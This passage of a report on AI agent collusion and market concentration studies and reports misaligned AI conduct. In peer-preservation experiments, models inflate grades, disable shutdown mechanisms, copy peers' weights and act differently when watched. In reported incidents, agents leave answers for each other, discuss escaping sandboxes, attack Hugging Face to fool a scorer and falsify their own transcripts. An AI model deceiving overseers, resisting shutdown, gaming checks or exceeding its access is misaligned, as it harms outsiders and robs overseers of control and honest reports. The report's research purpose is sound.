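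GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points almost exactly evenly. Astra did, however, strongly favour its own group when Chen gave it an invented record of polarised groups, so favouritism is not limited to older models. Astra agents playing only with each other show no favouritism that they could copy, but in a mixed market they might copy it from other developers' agents.

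So labels may have much less influence in a market than they did in the voting games, at least until agents have a shared history. A newcomer that reads a record of Claude agents helping GPT agents may do the same, which could sustain a coalition across developers. It may instead continue a division if the record shows each developer's agents helping only their own. Reputation was also important in the evolutionary models of favouritism, but Chen's agents learned from a log within a single conversation rather than over generations of selection.

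Chen also found that agents did not leave their group on their own to join a richer one, even when moving was free, but many agents running on weaker models joined when the richer group invited them. A coalition might therefore grow faster by recruiting than by waiting for others to notice its profits. After a betrayal within a group, a public reprimand from the other members restored cooperation better than an apology or compensation from the culprits, so a cartel might also recover from cheating by its members through public reprimands.

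The size of these effects depends on wording. Rewriting the instructions in plain prose removed the effect of history in some older models, such as GPT-4.1 mini, but the effect persisted in the nine stronger models under every wording. The groups were also arbitrary. Agents from different developers might differ in ways that matter to one another, such as reliability, which could strengthen or weaken the effect.

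### Humans as the other group

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested the division between AI and humans more directly. They asked 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, to each choose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others. In one version, the middle option gives each recipient 12 points, and each step to one side moves a point from the recipient in the other group to the recipient in the agent's own group.

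By default, these agents favoured their own group over other AI agents but not over humans. With two groups of agents, they gave an average of about 15 points to their own group and 9 to the other. When Wang and colleagues told them that everyone in the other group was human, the agents split the points almost evenly. The same happened in two further versions, where the other group lost either more or less than one point for each point the agent's own group gained.

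The bias against humans appeared only after Wang and colleagues added false statements to the agents' profiles or memories suggesting that the supposed humans were simulated. With these statements in memory, the average split was about 16 to 8, slightly more uneven than between two groups of agents. A filter that removed unverified claims about identity made the choices nearly even again.

Wang and colleagues' experiment pushed agents towards believing that their partners were not human. It did not test agents that simply didn't know, although the paper describes the bias as returning when agents are "uncertain" whether a partner is human. The agents also gave up no points of their own, and Chen's results suggest that having to give up points would have weakened the effect of the labels. Finally, the agents played middle-school students, and an agent in that role may not behave like one that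 thinks of itself as an AI.

The finding still suggests a practical weakness, because an agent on the internet often can't verify who it is dealing with, and a person who writes through an AI assistant may look like another AI. If agents are fair only to those they believe are people, another agent could lead them to treat customers unfairly by telling them that the customers are not real.

Writing style can put people at a disadvantage without any such belief. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between consumer products, academic papers or films using descriptions written by people or by language models. The models chose the item with the AI-written description more often than human participants did. This comparison helps separate bias from quality, because people should also prefer the AI-written descriptions if they are simply better.

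Such a preference may not involve recognising another AI. In studies reviewed by Del Giudice and colleagues, models judging text tended to favour their own output, but the findings differ on whether the models recognise it or merely find it more predictable. In the voting games, each model found messages from its own family slightly more predictable, but the difference was too small to explain the factions. An agent that buys from whoever writes the most familiar prose could still leave human sellers worse off, even if it has no agreement with the AI sellers.

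### Protecting other models from shutdown

The most striking evidence of AI agents siding with one another comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026), a study by researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses. They tested eight models: two from Google (Gemini 3 Flash and Pro), two from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5), and one each from OpenAI (GPT-5.2), Z.ai (GLM-4.7), Moonshot AI (Kimi K2.5) and DeepSeek (V3.1). A fictional company asked an agent either to evaluate another agent, its peer, or to manage servers that held the peer's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the agent did its job faithfully, the peer would be shut down or deleted.

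The agent had no instruction to protect the peer. It was told only how the two had got on in earlier games, as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. All eight models still protected the peer sometimes. They inflated its grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied its weights to another server, or followed the rules only when someone seemed to be watching. They did this more often for trusted peers, but they sometimes did it for uncooperative ones too.

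Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports some of the highest rates of models protecting their peers. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to carry out tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, calling them unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal.

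Potter and colleagues also measured how often models inflated grades when the company's documents did not mention a shutdown, and subtracted that rate to separate protection from careless grading. An agent tidying a server might also save any file that looks valuable, so the team's follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, compares a peer's weights with a database of customer transactions.

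Having a peer also made some models more likely to protect themselves. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with a peer and 1% without one. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found similar increases, from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. The four models in that study responded in three different ways: working around the shutdown, refusing on moral grounds or complying fully. A model that complies fully would be a valuable inspector on a mixed panel.

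### Peers from another developer, and human colleagues

By default, the peer in the Berkeley and Santa Cruz scenarios came from the agent's own model family. A Gemini agent, for example, evaluated another agent named Gemini. The high rates therefore apply to protection within one developer's family and do not establish that Gemini would protect Claude as much. To test this, the follow-up pairs Gemini and Claude agents with each other, with Llama, and with a fictional model.

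A replication provides indirect evidence that a shared developer is not the main cause. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an online report, repeated some of the tests on five of the original models. It then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score, keeping the history of trust the same. Across the four models in this comparison, protection did not differ significantly between AI and human colleagues. If a model bends the rules about as readily for a person as for an agent from its own family, loyalty to a developer or to AI in general seems an unlikely explanation.

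This is only partly reassuring, because an inspector that protects every agent it has worked with is still unreliable, and its leniency could extend to other developers' agents once they have a good record with it. Assigning inspectors that have never interacted with the agents they inspect might help more than using inspectors from another developer, although uncooperative peers also received some protection.

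### How artificial the scenarios were

The scenarios made the conflict unusually clear-cut, because a company policy made the other agent's survival depend on one evaluation. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research from March 2026 on earlier experiments in which models schemed to save themselves. The research found that the scheming came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving a goal, and that it almost vanished without them. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz research, replied that her team's prompts did not contain such language.

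However, the default instructions told agents to make a plan and keep using their tools until the task was finished. The follow-up includes a version without these instructions. Song's team also ran some scenarios in the software that businesses use to build agents, which made the tools more realistic but not the situations the agents faced. Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied its peer's weights in these runs.

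Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, object more broadly that existing shutdown tests, including the one by Potter and colleagues, cover few situations and that models may recognise them as tests. Biyani and colleagues instead inserted requests to stop into recorded programming and computer tasks, and gave the agents a way to check that a request was genuine. Seven models, most of them newer, failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in real developers' sessions.

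These rates are far below the highest ones for protecting peers, but the tests concerned an agent's own work and did not threaten another agent. The rates also depended on the check. When Biyani and colleagues removed it, Claude Fable 5's rate of non-compliance on one set of tasks rose from 0% to 23%. An agent that ignores an unverified order to stop may reasonably be guarding against an impostor.

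Exact rates were unstable even when the replication used the original scenarios. Its results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. The original team also got different results when it ran Gemini 3 Flash again, perhaps because Google had changed the model. More reasoning increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. These differences are a reason not to treat 99.7% as a fixed property of Gemini. The tendency to favour trusted peers still appeared in most of the repeated tests.

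### From favouritism to collusion

An agent can favour a group without colluding with it. The voting games had no outsider, and the agents who shared points were not trying to exploit anyone outside the game. The shutdown scenarios did have a victim, the company that relied on an honest evaluation, but the protected peer was little more than a name and a record and did nothing in return. Song said her team did not know why the models protected it. Possible explanations range from role-play to safety training that made the models too reluctant to cause harm.

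One-sided leniency can still do the same harm as an agreement. Suppose two agents inspect each other's work, and each would rather pass faulty work than get the other shut down. Both will approve bad work without exchanging a message or expecting a favour in return. Tempting one agent to cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the vending cartel, would not stop this, because the agents have no agreement to break. Limiting messages, as Drexler advises, would not be enough either, but hiding the consequences of a bad report from the agents might help.

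A price cartel needs something more durable, because each member could profit by leaving. Chen's version in which favouritism meant giving up points comes closest to testing this, and agents gave them up mainly to follow an example they had seen. That could keep an existing cartel together, but it doesn't explain how one would start. Favouring colleagues could also protect outsiders if the colleagues include humans, as it did in the replication.

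An agent's open refusal affects a company differently from its deception. When Claude Haiku refused to help shut down a peer, the company could not use it as an inspector but learned that there was a problem. Gemini instead inflated a grade, which left the company with a false report. A test that counts both as protection of peers may therefore overstate how often agents conspire, though it still shows that human instructions do not always determine what agents do.

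These experiments give little sign that agents have a fixed loyalty to a developer or to AI as a whole. Colours divided agents as effectively as the names of model families, and in one model, favouritism disappeared when the agent believed its partner was human. More developers would give agents more labels to divide along, but whether agents divided would depend on what they could see of one another and how earlier agents had behaved. Showing every agent a record of generous dealings between agents from different developers could unite them, even if each knows who made the others.

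## Collusion observed outside the laboratory

In the experiments on favouritism, researchers decided which agents would meet, but in two cases in the spring and summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was running found one another and set up message boards that nobody had planned. These are the best-documented cases of AI agents working together at the expense of real outsiders. Both began in OpenAI's own tests rather than in a customer's business, and investigators traced both to OpenAI's models.

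### The German wiki

DseWiki, a public German-language wiki for programmers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that AI agents using 3,700 names then posted some 18,000 messages there over about six weeks. The agents were taking a timed web research test and left each other answers so that they could finish in time. They also shared advice on escaping OpenAI's restrictions and impersonating the site's moderators.

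Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. Names are weak evidence because an agent can call itself anything, but OpenAI later confirmed the incident.

Much of the harm fell on the wiki's moderators. Willison (2026) gives a timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. A moderator noticed the messages on 2 June and began cleaning up. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 more edits. On 19 June they worked out that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and started saving backup copies under names beginning with ZZZ. The collusion also harmed OpenAI, which was not part of it, because a test in which agents copy answers does not measure what each can do alone.

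The agents also used other sites. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes about 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki and more than 100 messages elsewhere about one task on cancer statistics in Iowa.

The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, discovered the wiki messages and published its findings on 4 September. The group had started looking for AI agents on the open web after other OpenAI agents carried out an attack in July. The researchers asked Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's model, what kinds of site such agents might be able to write to, and its suggestions included old wikis. A rival developer's model therefore helped expose the collusion, but it was answering a general question and had no opportunity to join in.

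OpenAI had apparently known about the incident for some time. The Nightingale researchers found that the messages stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the wiki. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. It described the incident as misalignment, meaning that its AI systems had failed to follow human intentions, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. On 16 September it set out its own rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

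### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack was a separate event that targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The wiki agents had permission to browse the web, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face first had to break out of an isolated environment. According to Nolan, researchers inferred from this difference that separate groups of agents were responsible.

OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they shared an internal service for installing software, and some discovered that they could leave messages in it. The first message on the main board was a request for help with an impossible task.

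The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, about 1,200 used the board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The collusion was between agents from a single developer, but it did not require every agent to run on the same model.

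The agents wanted a general way to fool the program that scored their work. One became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others attacked Hugging Face because they hoped data there would reveal how the scoring worked. Many recognised that this was outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined in. METR attributes this to a belief that the research would be useful to all of them and a general inclination to help their peers.

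Some agents even ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. They often gave up little by doing so. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets, and told some that they had no chance of a valid score anyway. In the donation game, *c* would be close to zero for such an agent, so even a slight reason to help would be enough. The cooperation also had limits, and at one point some agents blocked others' work on the Hugging Face servers and ignored requests to pause.

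According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data, as well as credentials for the company's messaging platform. They later took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and OpenAI delayed some of its training.

The agents themselves gained nothing. Most already had an answer that would have passed, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do. Strictly speaking, this was only an attempt at collusion, because there was no joint benefit.

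OpenAI thinks the habit of communicating began in training where agents were meant to work in teams, then spread to tasks where they were not. If so, the cause was a feature of one developer's training, which all its agents could share. But the incident weakens the case for Drexler's advice to rely on limited communication. OpenAI had not given these agents any way to exchange messages, and they used a shared tool instead. Agents from different developers could use a shared tool in the same way.

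### Investigating agents with their own model

METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens long. They therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do much of the reading. This was an unplanned example of a developer's model checking the work of models from its own family.

Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made the change look harmless. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific evidence that Sol was lying, but could not rule it out. Poor judgement and loyalty would explain the summary equally well. Having another developer's model summarise the same transcripts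 would help distinguish them.

The transcripts were not entirely reliable either, because in at least 7% of them agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. METR found only small, obvious attempts at this, and noted that more careful falsification would have been harder to detect. The agents said they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, but the same falsification could mislead a human investigator.

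### Agents from different developers

There appears to be no well-documented case of agents from different developers colluding in deployment. The vending machine cartels among Claude, GPT and Kimi were real agreements, but their customers were simulated.

In a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to the institute's *Incident Report*. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of this, while one running on GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple of such actions. This is evidence of misconduct by both companies' models, but not of cooperation between them.

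METR cites the same incident as a sign that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. Agents with similar habits might look for each other in similar places, and any of them can use a public wiki. An agent from another developer could have read the answers on DseWiki or added its own. The incident is not an example of a cross-developer coalition, though it makes one easier to imagine.

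Collusion might also be observed on social networks for AI agents. On Moltbook, agents belonging to thousands of different users post, comment and vote, and they run on models from several developers, including Claude and GPT. But a post proposing a plot against humans is not enough to show collusion. An observer would need to know which models wrote the post and the replies, whether any of the agents acted on it, and who was harmed. Owners can also tell their agents what to write, so a conspiratorial thread may be a person's joke.

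### Pricing software

Evidence from real markets comes mostly from older kinds of software. Keppo and colleagues point out that businesses started using language models to set prices too recently for researchers to have much public data.

The best-known field study, by Assad and colleagues (2024), looked at German petrol stations. In markets with two stations, profit margins rose only if both adopted pricing software. If margins had risen because the software judged demand better than people did, a station should have gained by adopting it alone. The result is what one would expect if the two programs had learned not to undercut each other.

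Keppo and colleagues suggest that similarity may have been necessary for this coordination, which fits their own finding that a language model and a simpler algorithm collude poorly with each other. However, the petrol study compared stations with and without software, not stations with the same supplier and stations with different ones. Assad and colleagues could not observe which software each station used, and inferred that a station had adopted software from sudden changes in its pricing. Two programs from rival suppliers might have raised margins just as much.

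The role of a common supplier is clearer in the US Department of Justice's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data, and the department alleged that sharing it helped them coordinate. Under a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage could no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend current rents, and any confidential data it used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. The settlement does not establish that the landlords colluded.

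The landlords were separately owned businesses, so counting competitors would have made the market look more diverse than its pricing was. For AI agents, the closest parallel is collusion within one developer, because a single supplier served many rivals. The proposed remedy restricted the flow of data but did not change the number of suppliers. That seems sensible, since the controlled pricing experiments also found that prices fell when one seller could not see its rival's prices. More suppliers would help only if each kept its clients' data to itself.

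### Why the cases give no rate

Two large incidents among one developer's agents and none between developers are weak evidence that diversity reduces collusion, because people run thousands of copies of one developer's models together much more often than they run a comparable mixture. Developers usually test their own models, so a coalition between OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's could hardly have formed in either of OpenAI's tests. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a group of DeepMind agents that began to cheat while solving mathematics problems, and there too one company was running many agents at once.

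Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 groups whose agents all come from one developer and 50 groups that mix agents from different developers. If 1% of each kind collude and people discover half of the cases, they will discover on average five single-developer cases and 0.25 mixed cases. The chance that they discover no mixed case is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%. If mixed groups colluded twice as often, that chance would still be about 60%.

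Del Giudice and colleagues write that systems increasingly mix models from several providers, but nobody seems to have published a count of such systems that would allow a comparison with single-provider ones. A useful comparison would also need systems working under similar conditions. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, a great deal of computing power and weakened safeguards. A mixed customer service team with none of these might behave well for reasons unrelated to its mix of developers.

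Which cases become known also depends on who is looking. The Nightingale researchers searched public websites, and many of the agents they found had put OpenAI's name in their own names. Within days of their report, volunteers were finding more sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Agents that used a private channel and unremarkable names would have been much harder to find. OpenAI had its own logs, but *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company either did not discover or did not disclose two incidents it rated "critical" until months afterwards.

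A coalition of agents from different developers might be harder still to reconstruct. METR could trace messages on the board to the agents that wrote them because OpenAI held the transcripts and agreed to share them. If half the agents had been Anthropic's, investigators would have needed both companies' records, and either company could have refused. But both companies would also have had a chance to notice the collusion, and each might have reported the other's agents more readily than its own. It is unclear whether such coalitions are more or less likely to be discovered than those among a single developer's agents.

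## How concentrated AI development is

The number of developers supplying AI agents partly determines how often agents from different developers get a chance to collude. Counting companies overstates this number, because many companies release language models but a few supply most of what businesses use. Economists face the same problem when they judge whether a market has enough competitors, and their usual index of market concentration also works for AI developers.

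### The index and the effective number of developers

The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* is the sum of the squared market shares. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives the example of four firms with 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of a market:

30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 2,600.

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of very many small firms scores close to zero. If the shares are written as fractions, the same sum is 0.26. Its inverse, about 3.8, is the *effective number* of firms, which means this market is as concentrated as one with 3.8 equal firms. The earlier hypothetical industry, in which one developer has 46% of the agents and nine others have 6% each, has ten developers but an effective number of 4.1.

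US agencies consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800, equivalent to fewer than about 5.6 equal-sized firms. In a highly concentrated market, they consider an increase of more than 100 points from a merger significant. The agencies set these thresholds in 2023 guidelines, and JD Supra's *Here to Stay?* reports that they confirmed in February 2025 that they would keep them. The thresholds are for judging mergers, and nobody has worked out what level would make collusion among AI agents likely.

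Published figures usually name the largest developers and group the rest together, so the index can only be calculated as a range. It is lowest if the unnamed developers are too small to affect it, and highest if they are as few and as large as the published figures allow.

### Shares in 2026

The best-known figures on business spending come from *2026* (2026), an annual report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. It estimates that Anthropic received 55% of what businesses spent on *APIs*, the connections through which their software calls a model, while OpenAI received 31% and Google 9%. According to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), the report draws on a September survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at US businesses.

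Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm, has invested in OpenAI, and its survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, puts OpenAI's share of large companies' spending at about 56%. So each firm's survey ranks a company it has invested in first. Timing may partly explain this, because the Andreessen Horowitz survey is older and Anthropic was already gaining on OpenAI.

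The two surveys agree more closely on how concentrated the market is than on which developer leads it. A developer with 56% of spending alone adds 3,136 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, so the effective number of developers cannot be above 3.2, however many others share the remaining 44%. Menlo's figures give about 2.5.

Two other sources come closer to measuring use. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) reports an August survey in which the news site VentureBeat asked businesses which platform they mainly use to build and coordinate their agents. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models, publishes each developer's share of those requests.

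| What is counted | Largest share | Index | Effective number | Fewest developers with a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on APIs, September | Anthropic, 55% | 4,067–4,092 | 2.4–2.5 | 1 |
| Main agent platform at 162 businesses, August | OpenAI, 33% | 1,773–2,417 | 4.1–5.6 | 2 |
| Requests on OpenRouter, one week in October | DeepSeek, 26.5% | 1,627–1,641 | 6.1 | 3 |

The last column matters for any coalition that needs more than half of all agents. Anthropic's agents could form such a coalition by themselves if spending reflected the number of agents, but it would take agents from at least three developers if requests reflected it instead.

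Anthropic has 55% of the spending in the first row, but only 11% of businesses named its platform as their main one, and it received 5.5% of OpenRouter's requests. The platform figure is only a rough guide to whose agents are running, because a business can build on one company's platform and use another's models. OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who deal directly with a developer or a cloud company, so they probably understate the largest American developers' shares. OpenRouter is also not a neutral source on the size of the whole market, since it sells access to models, and Menlo has invested in it too.

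Many businesses also buy from more than one developer. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses customer payment data from Ramp, a payments company, and reports that 44.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic in October and 40.6% paid OpenAI. A business can appear in both figures, so they are not market shares. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% paid both companies, which is half of all the businesses that paid for AI.

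The two companies' agents do not necessarily work together in those businesses, since one department may use Claude while another uses GPT. But where they do, even a concentrated market can give agents from different developers many opportunities to form coalitions.

### Spending, tokens and running agents

Developers' shares of spending differ from their shares of use mainly because prices differ. Menlo estimates that businesses pay an average of $0.13 per million tokens for *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, and about $0.70 for closed models, which only the developer or its partners can run. Open-weight models accounted for 19% of businesses' tokens but only 4% of their spending. The gap is wider on OpenRouter, where open-weight models processed 78% of tokens in late November but closed models received nearly three quarters of the spending, according to the company's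 *State of AI 2026* (2026).

A coalition's strength depends on what its agents can do, and a thousand cheap agents may be able to do more than ten expensive ones. Tokens are therefore a better guide to that strength than revenue, at least for collusion that needs many agents. DeepSeek is much larger by tokens than in Menlo's figures. 刘 (2026) reports in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* that OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, and that DeepSeek's two most-used models accounted for about 80 trillion of them, or 38%. A month earlier, DeepSeek had 26.5% of requests.

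Token counts also don't measure how many agents are in use, because a single agent repeatedly rereads its instructions, files and earlier work, and each rereading adds to the count. In October, the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person, and 99% of the tokens agents used were input.

Counting requests avoids this but gives too much weight to human users. OpenRouter classifies its customers' accounts by behavior, such as how often they call tools and how quickly one request follows another. In November, the accounts that behaved like agents sent 79% of tokens but made only 21% of requests. The effective number of 6.1 in the table therefore mostly describes use by other accounts.

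Concentration also varies by kind of work. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) calculated the index separately for different uses of OpenRouter in 2025 and found that a few commercial developers dominated translation, programming, and legal and health-related tasks. An industry could therefore look diverse overall while one developer's agents wrote most of the software that hospitals or banks depend on. For a coalition that needs control of a particular system, such as a payment network, the relevant measure is each developer's share of the agents with access to that system.

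Customers are concentrated too. Kharazian reports that 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data account for 80% of those businesses' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of this 1% are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. If spending roughly tracks the number of agents, most agents from these two developers work for a small group of similar companies. A few businesses could then do a lot to prevent collusion by monitoring their own agents, but a bad instruction template could also spread quickly among them.

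### Open models and the power to change them

Open-weight models make a developer's share harder to interpret, because the developer does not control every copy. If Anthropic found that Claude agents were fixing prices, it could change the model on its own servers and those of its partners. DeepSeek could release a corrected version of its model, but it could not make people who had downloaded the old one replace it.

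All copies of one DeepSeek model count as one system when we assess the risk that many agents will start colluding for the same reason, no matter who runs them. But if we want to know how easily the collusion could be stopped, we should count each company that hosts the model separately. OpenRouter's customers could choose among 131 hosting companies in 2026, up from 78 a year earlier. This growth makes it less likely that one company can cut off every agent, which protects customers from losing service but also makes colluding agents harder to shut down.

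Use of open models is also fairly concentrated. 岳 reports that in Menlo's data, Moonshot AI's Kimi took 61% of businesses' spending on open models, DeepSeek 15%, Z.ai's GLM 11%, Meta's Llama 7% and Alibaba's Qwen 3%. That is equivalent to 2.4 developers with equal shares. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured requests to hosted open-weight models instead. It compared sixteen model families and found a concentration index of 2,020, equivalent to about five families with equal shares.

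### Agents that no market figure includes

Nobody appears to publish counts of running agents by developer, or data on what those agents have permission to do. Business surveys and OpenRouter's figures leave out consumer apps. Downloads of open-weight models would not measure the number of running agents either, because one downloaded copy may run thousands of agents and another may never run at all.

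The largest omission from sales and market share figures may be the agents that developers run for themselves, such as the OpenAI agents behind the attack on Hugging Face. These agents have no customers, but they can gain access to valuable computing power, as the OpenAI agents did when they took over one of the company's research clusters.

Inside an AI laboratory, most agents are likely to run on the laboratory's own models, so the effective number of developers there is probably close to one. Adding developers to the market would not change this, although it would limit how much of the world's computing power each laboratory held. A measure of collusion risk based only on sales therefore misses some of the places where collusion between agents built on the same developer's models could do the most damage.

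### Changes since 2023

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of the prices and providers of language models, found a steady fall in concentration up to early 2026.

| | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| Early 2024 | 3,215 | 3.1 |
| Early 2025 | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |

OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% over these three years, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% in 18 months. A Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,086 is highly concentrated under the current US guidelines, though the study describes the market as only moderately concentrated since 2025.

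Menlo's figures moved the other way over the following months. In 2025, Anthropic had 40% of business spending on APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, which made the effective number of developers about 3.5. By September 2026, that number had fallen to about 2.5. The concentration index rose by at least 1,150 points in a year, more than eleven times the increase that US agencies consider significant in a merger.

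Both trends could be real. The first series ends in early 2026, before much of the growth in agents, and it shows DeepSeek with a share that it does not have among Menlo's mostly American respondents. Agents may also have pushed businesses towards the most capable models, since a small difference in reliability matters more over a hundred steps than over one. Korinek and Vipra (2024) warned in *Concentrating Intelligence* that economies of scale might concentrate the industry, because the cost of training a model can be spread over any number of users.

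Concentration on OpenRouter seems to have risen as well. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July paper on supply-chain chokepoints, found that the largest developer there had 19% of use and calculated an index near 1,150, equivalent to about 8.7 developers of equal size. The calculation counts all the unnamed developers as one, so the true effective number was probably higher. By late November, DeepSeek's 38% of tokens alone put the index above 1,450.

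However, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found frequent turnover among the leading models and developers in data from OpenRouter and Microsoft. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the first week of December 2025, and less than a year later a DeepSeek model was. Such turnover should make cartels harder to sustain, but it also lets a single release quickly change how a large share of all agents behave.

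Concentration looks much lower when measured by who produces frontier models than by who uses them. *Artificial Intelligence* uses data from the research group Epoch AI to give an index of around 490 for 2025, equivalent to about 20 developers with equal shares. This figure includes models that hardly anyone runs, so it is a better guide to how many organisations could supply alternatives than to concentration among today's agents.

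Grouping those organisations by country gives a very different result. The index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, so the effective number of countries fell from 3.4 to 1.8. The United States and China account for almost all frontier models. Rules against collusion could therefore cover most developers if only those two governments adopted them, though each would probably hesitate to restrict its own developers unless the other did the same.

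### Suppliers that developers share

Developers that compete for customers often buy from the same suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI models run on. A company with more than half of a market adds more than 2,500 points to the index, so the effective number of chip designers must be below four. Google and Amazon design alternatives, but TSMC in Taiwan makes their most advanced chips as well as Nvidia's. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, so the effective number of suppliers at that point in the supply chain is one.

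Cloud computing is less concentrated than chipmaking. *Artificial Intelligence* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud companies, have 63% of the world market and that the index is 1,410, about the same as for a market of seven equal-sized companies. These figures cover cloud computing in general, and fewer companies may control the computing power that can train or run large AI models.

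*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced business relationships starting from 36 companies that provide models. The model-related part of the network contained 1,204 companies and other organisations, but relationships were so unevenly spread among them that their effective number was below 36. The study counted relationships without considering their size, and it notes that weighting them by revenue would probably show more concentration.

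Concentration among suppliers can also matter. Suppose six developers have equal shares of all agents. Three rent servers from one cloud company, two from a second and one from a third. The effective number of developers is six, but the effective number of cloud companies is 1/(0.5² + 0.33² + 0.17²), or about 2.6. If a flaw in a model causes collusion, the number of developers is the relevant measure. If agents exploit a service that everyone on one cloud shares, the number of cloud companies is more relevant, because as many as half of all agents could use that service to find one another.

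OpenAI's agents did something similar on a smaller scale when they turned a shared service for installing software into a message board. Chips are less likely to connect agents in this way. Two agents in separate data centres can't communicate just because both run on Nvidia chips. A chip shortage or an export ban could affect every developer at once, but that would not make their agents collude.

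A cloud company that two developers share could also help prevent collusion, because it might see connections between their agents that neither developer can see alone. It would need permission to look, and it might not want to report its largest customers.

Some AI developers also share investors. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, although Google competes with it. Microsoft, long OpenAI's main backer, announced in November 2025 that it and Nvidia would invest in Anthropic too. Common ownership does not by itself make Claude and GPT behave alike, because none of these investors trains the models of the companies it backs. But it could affect how the companies respond to evidence of collusion, since an investor in both would lose money if either had to withdraw a model.

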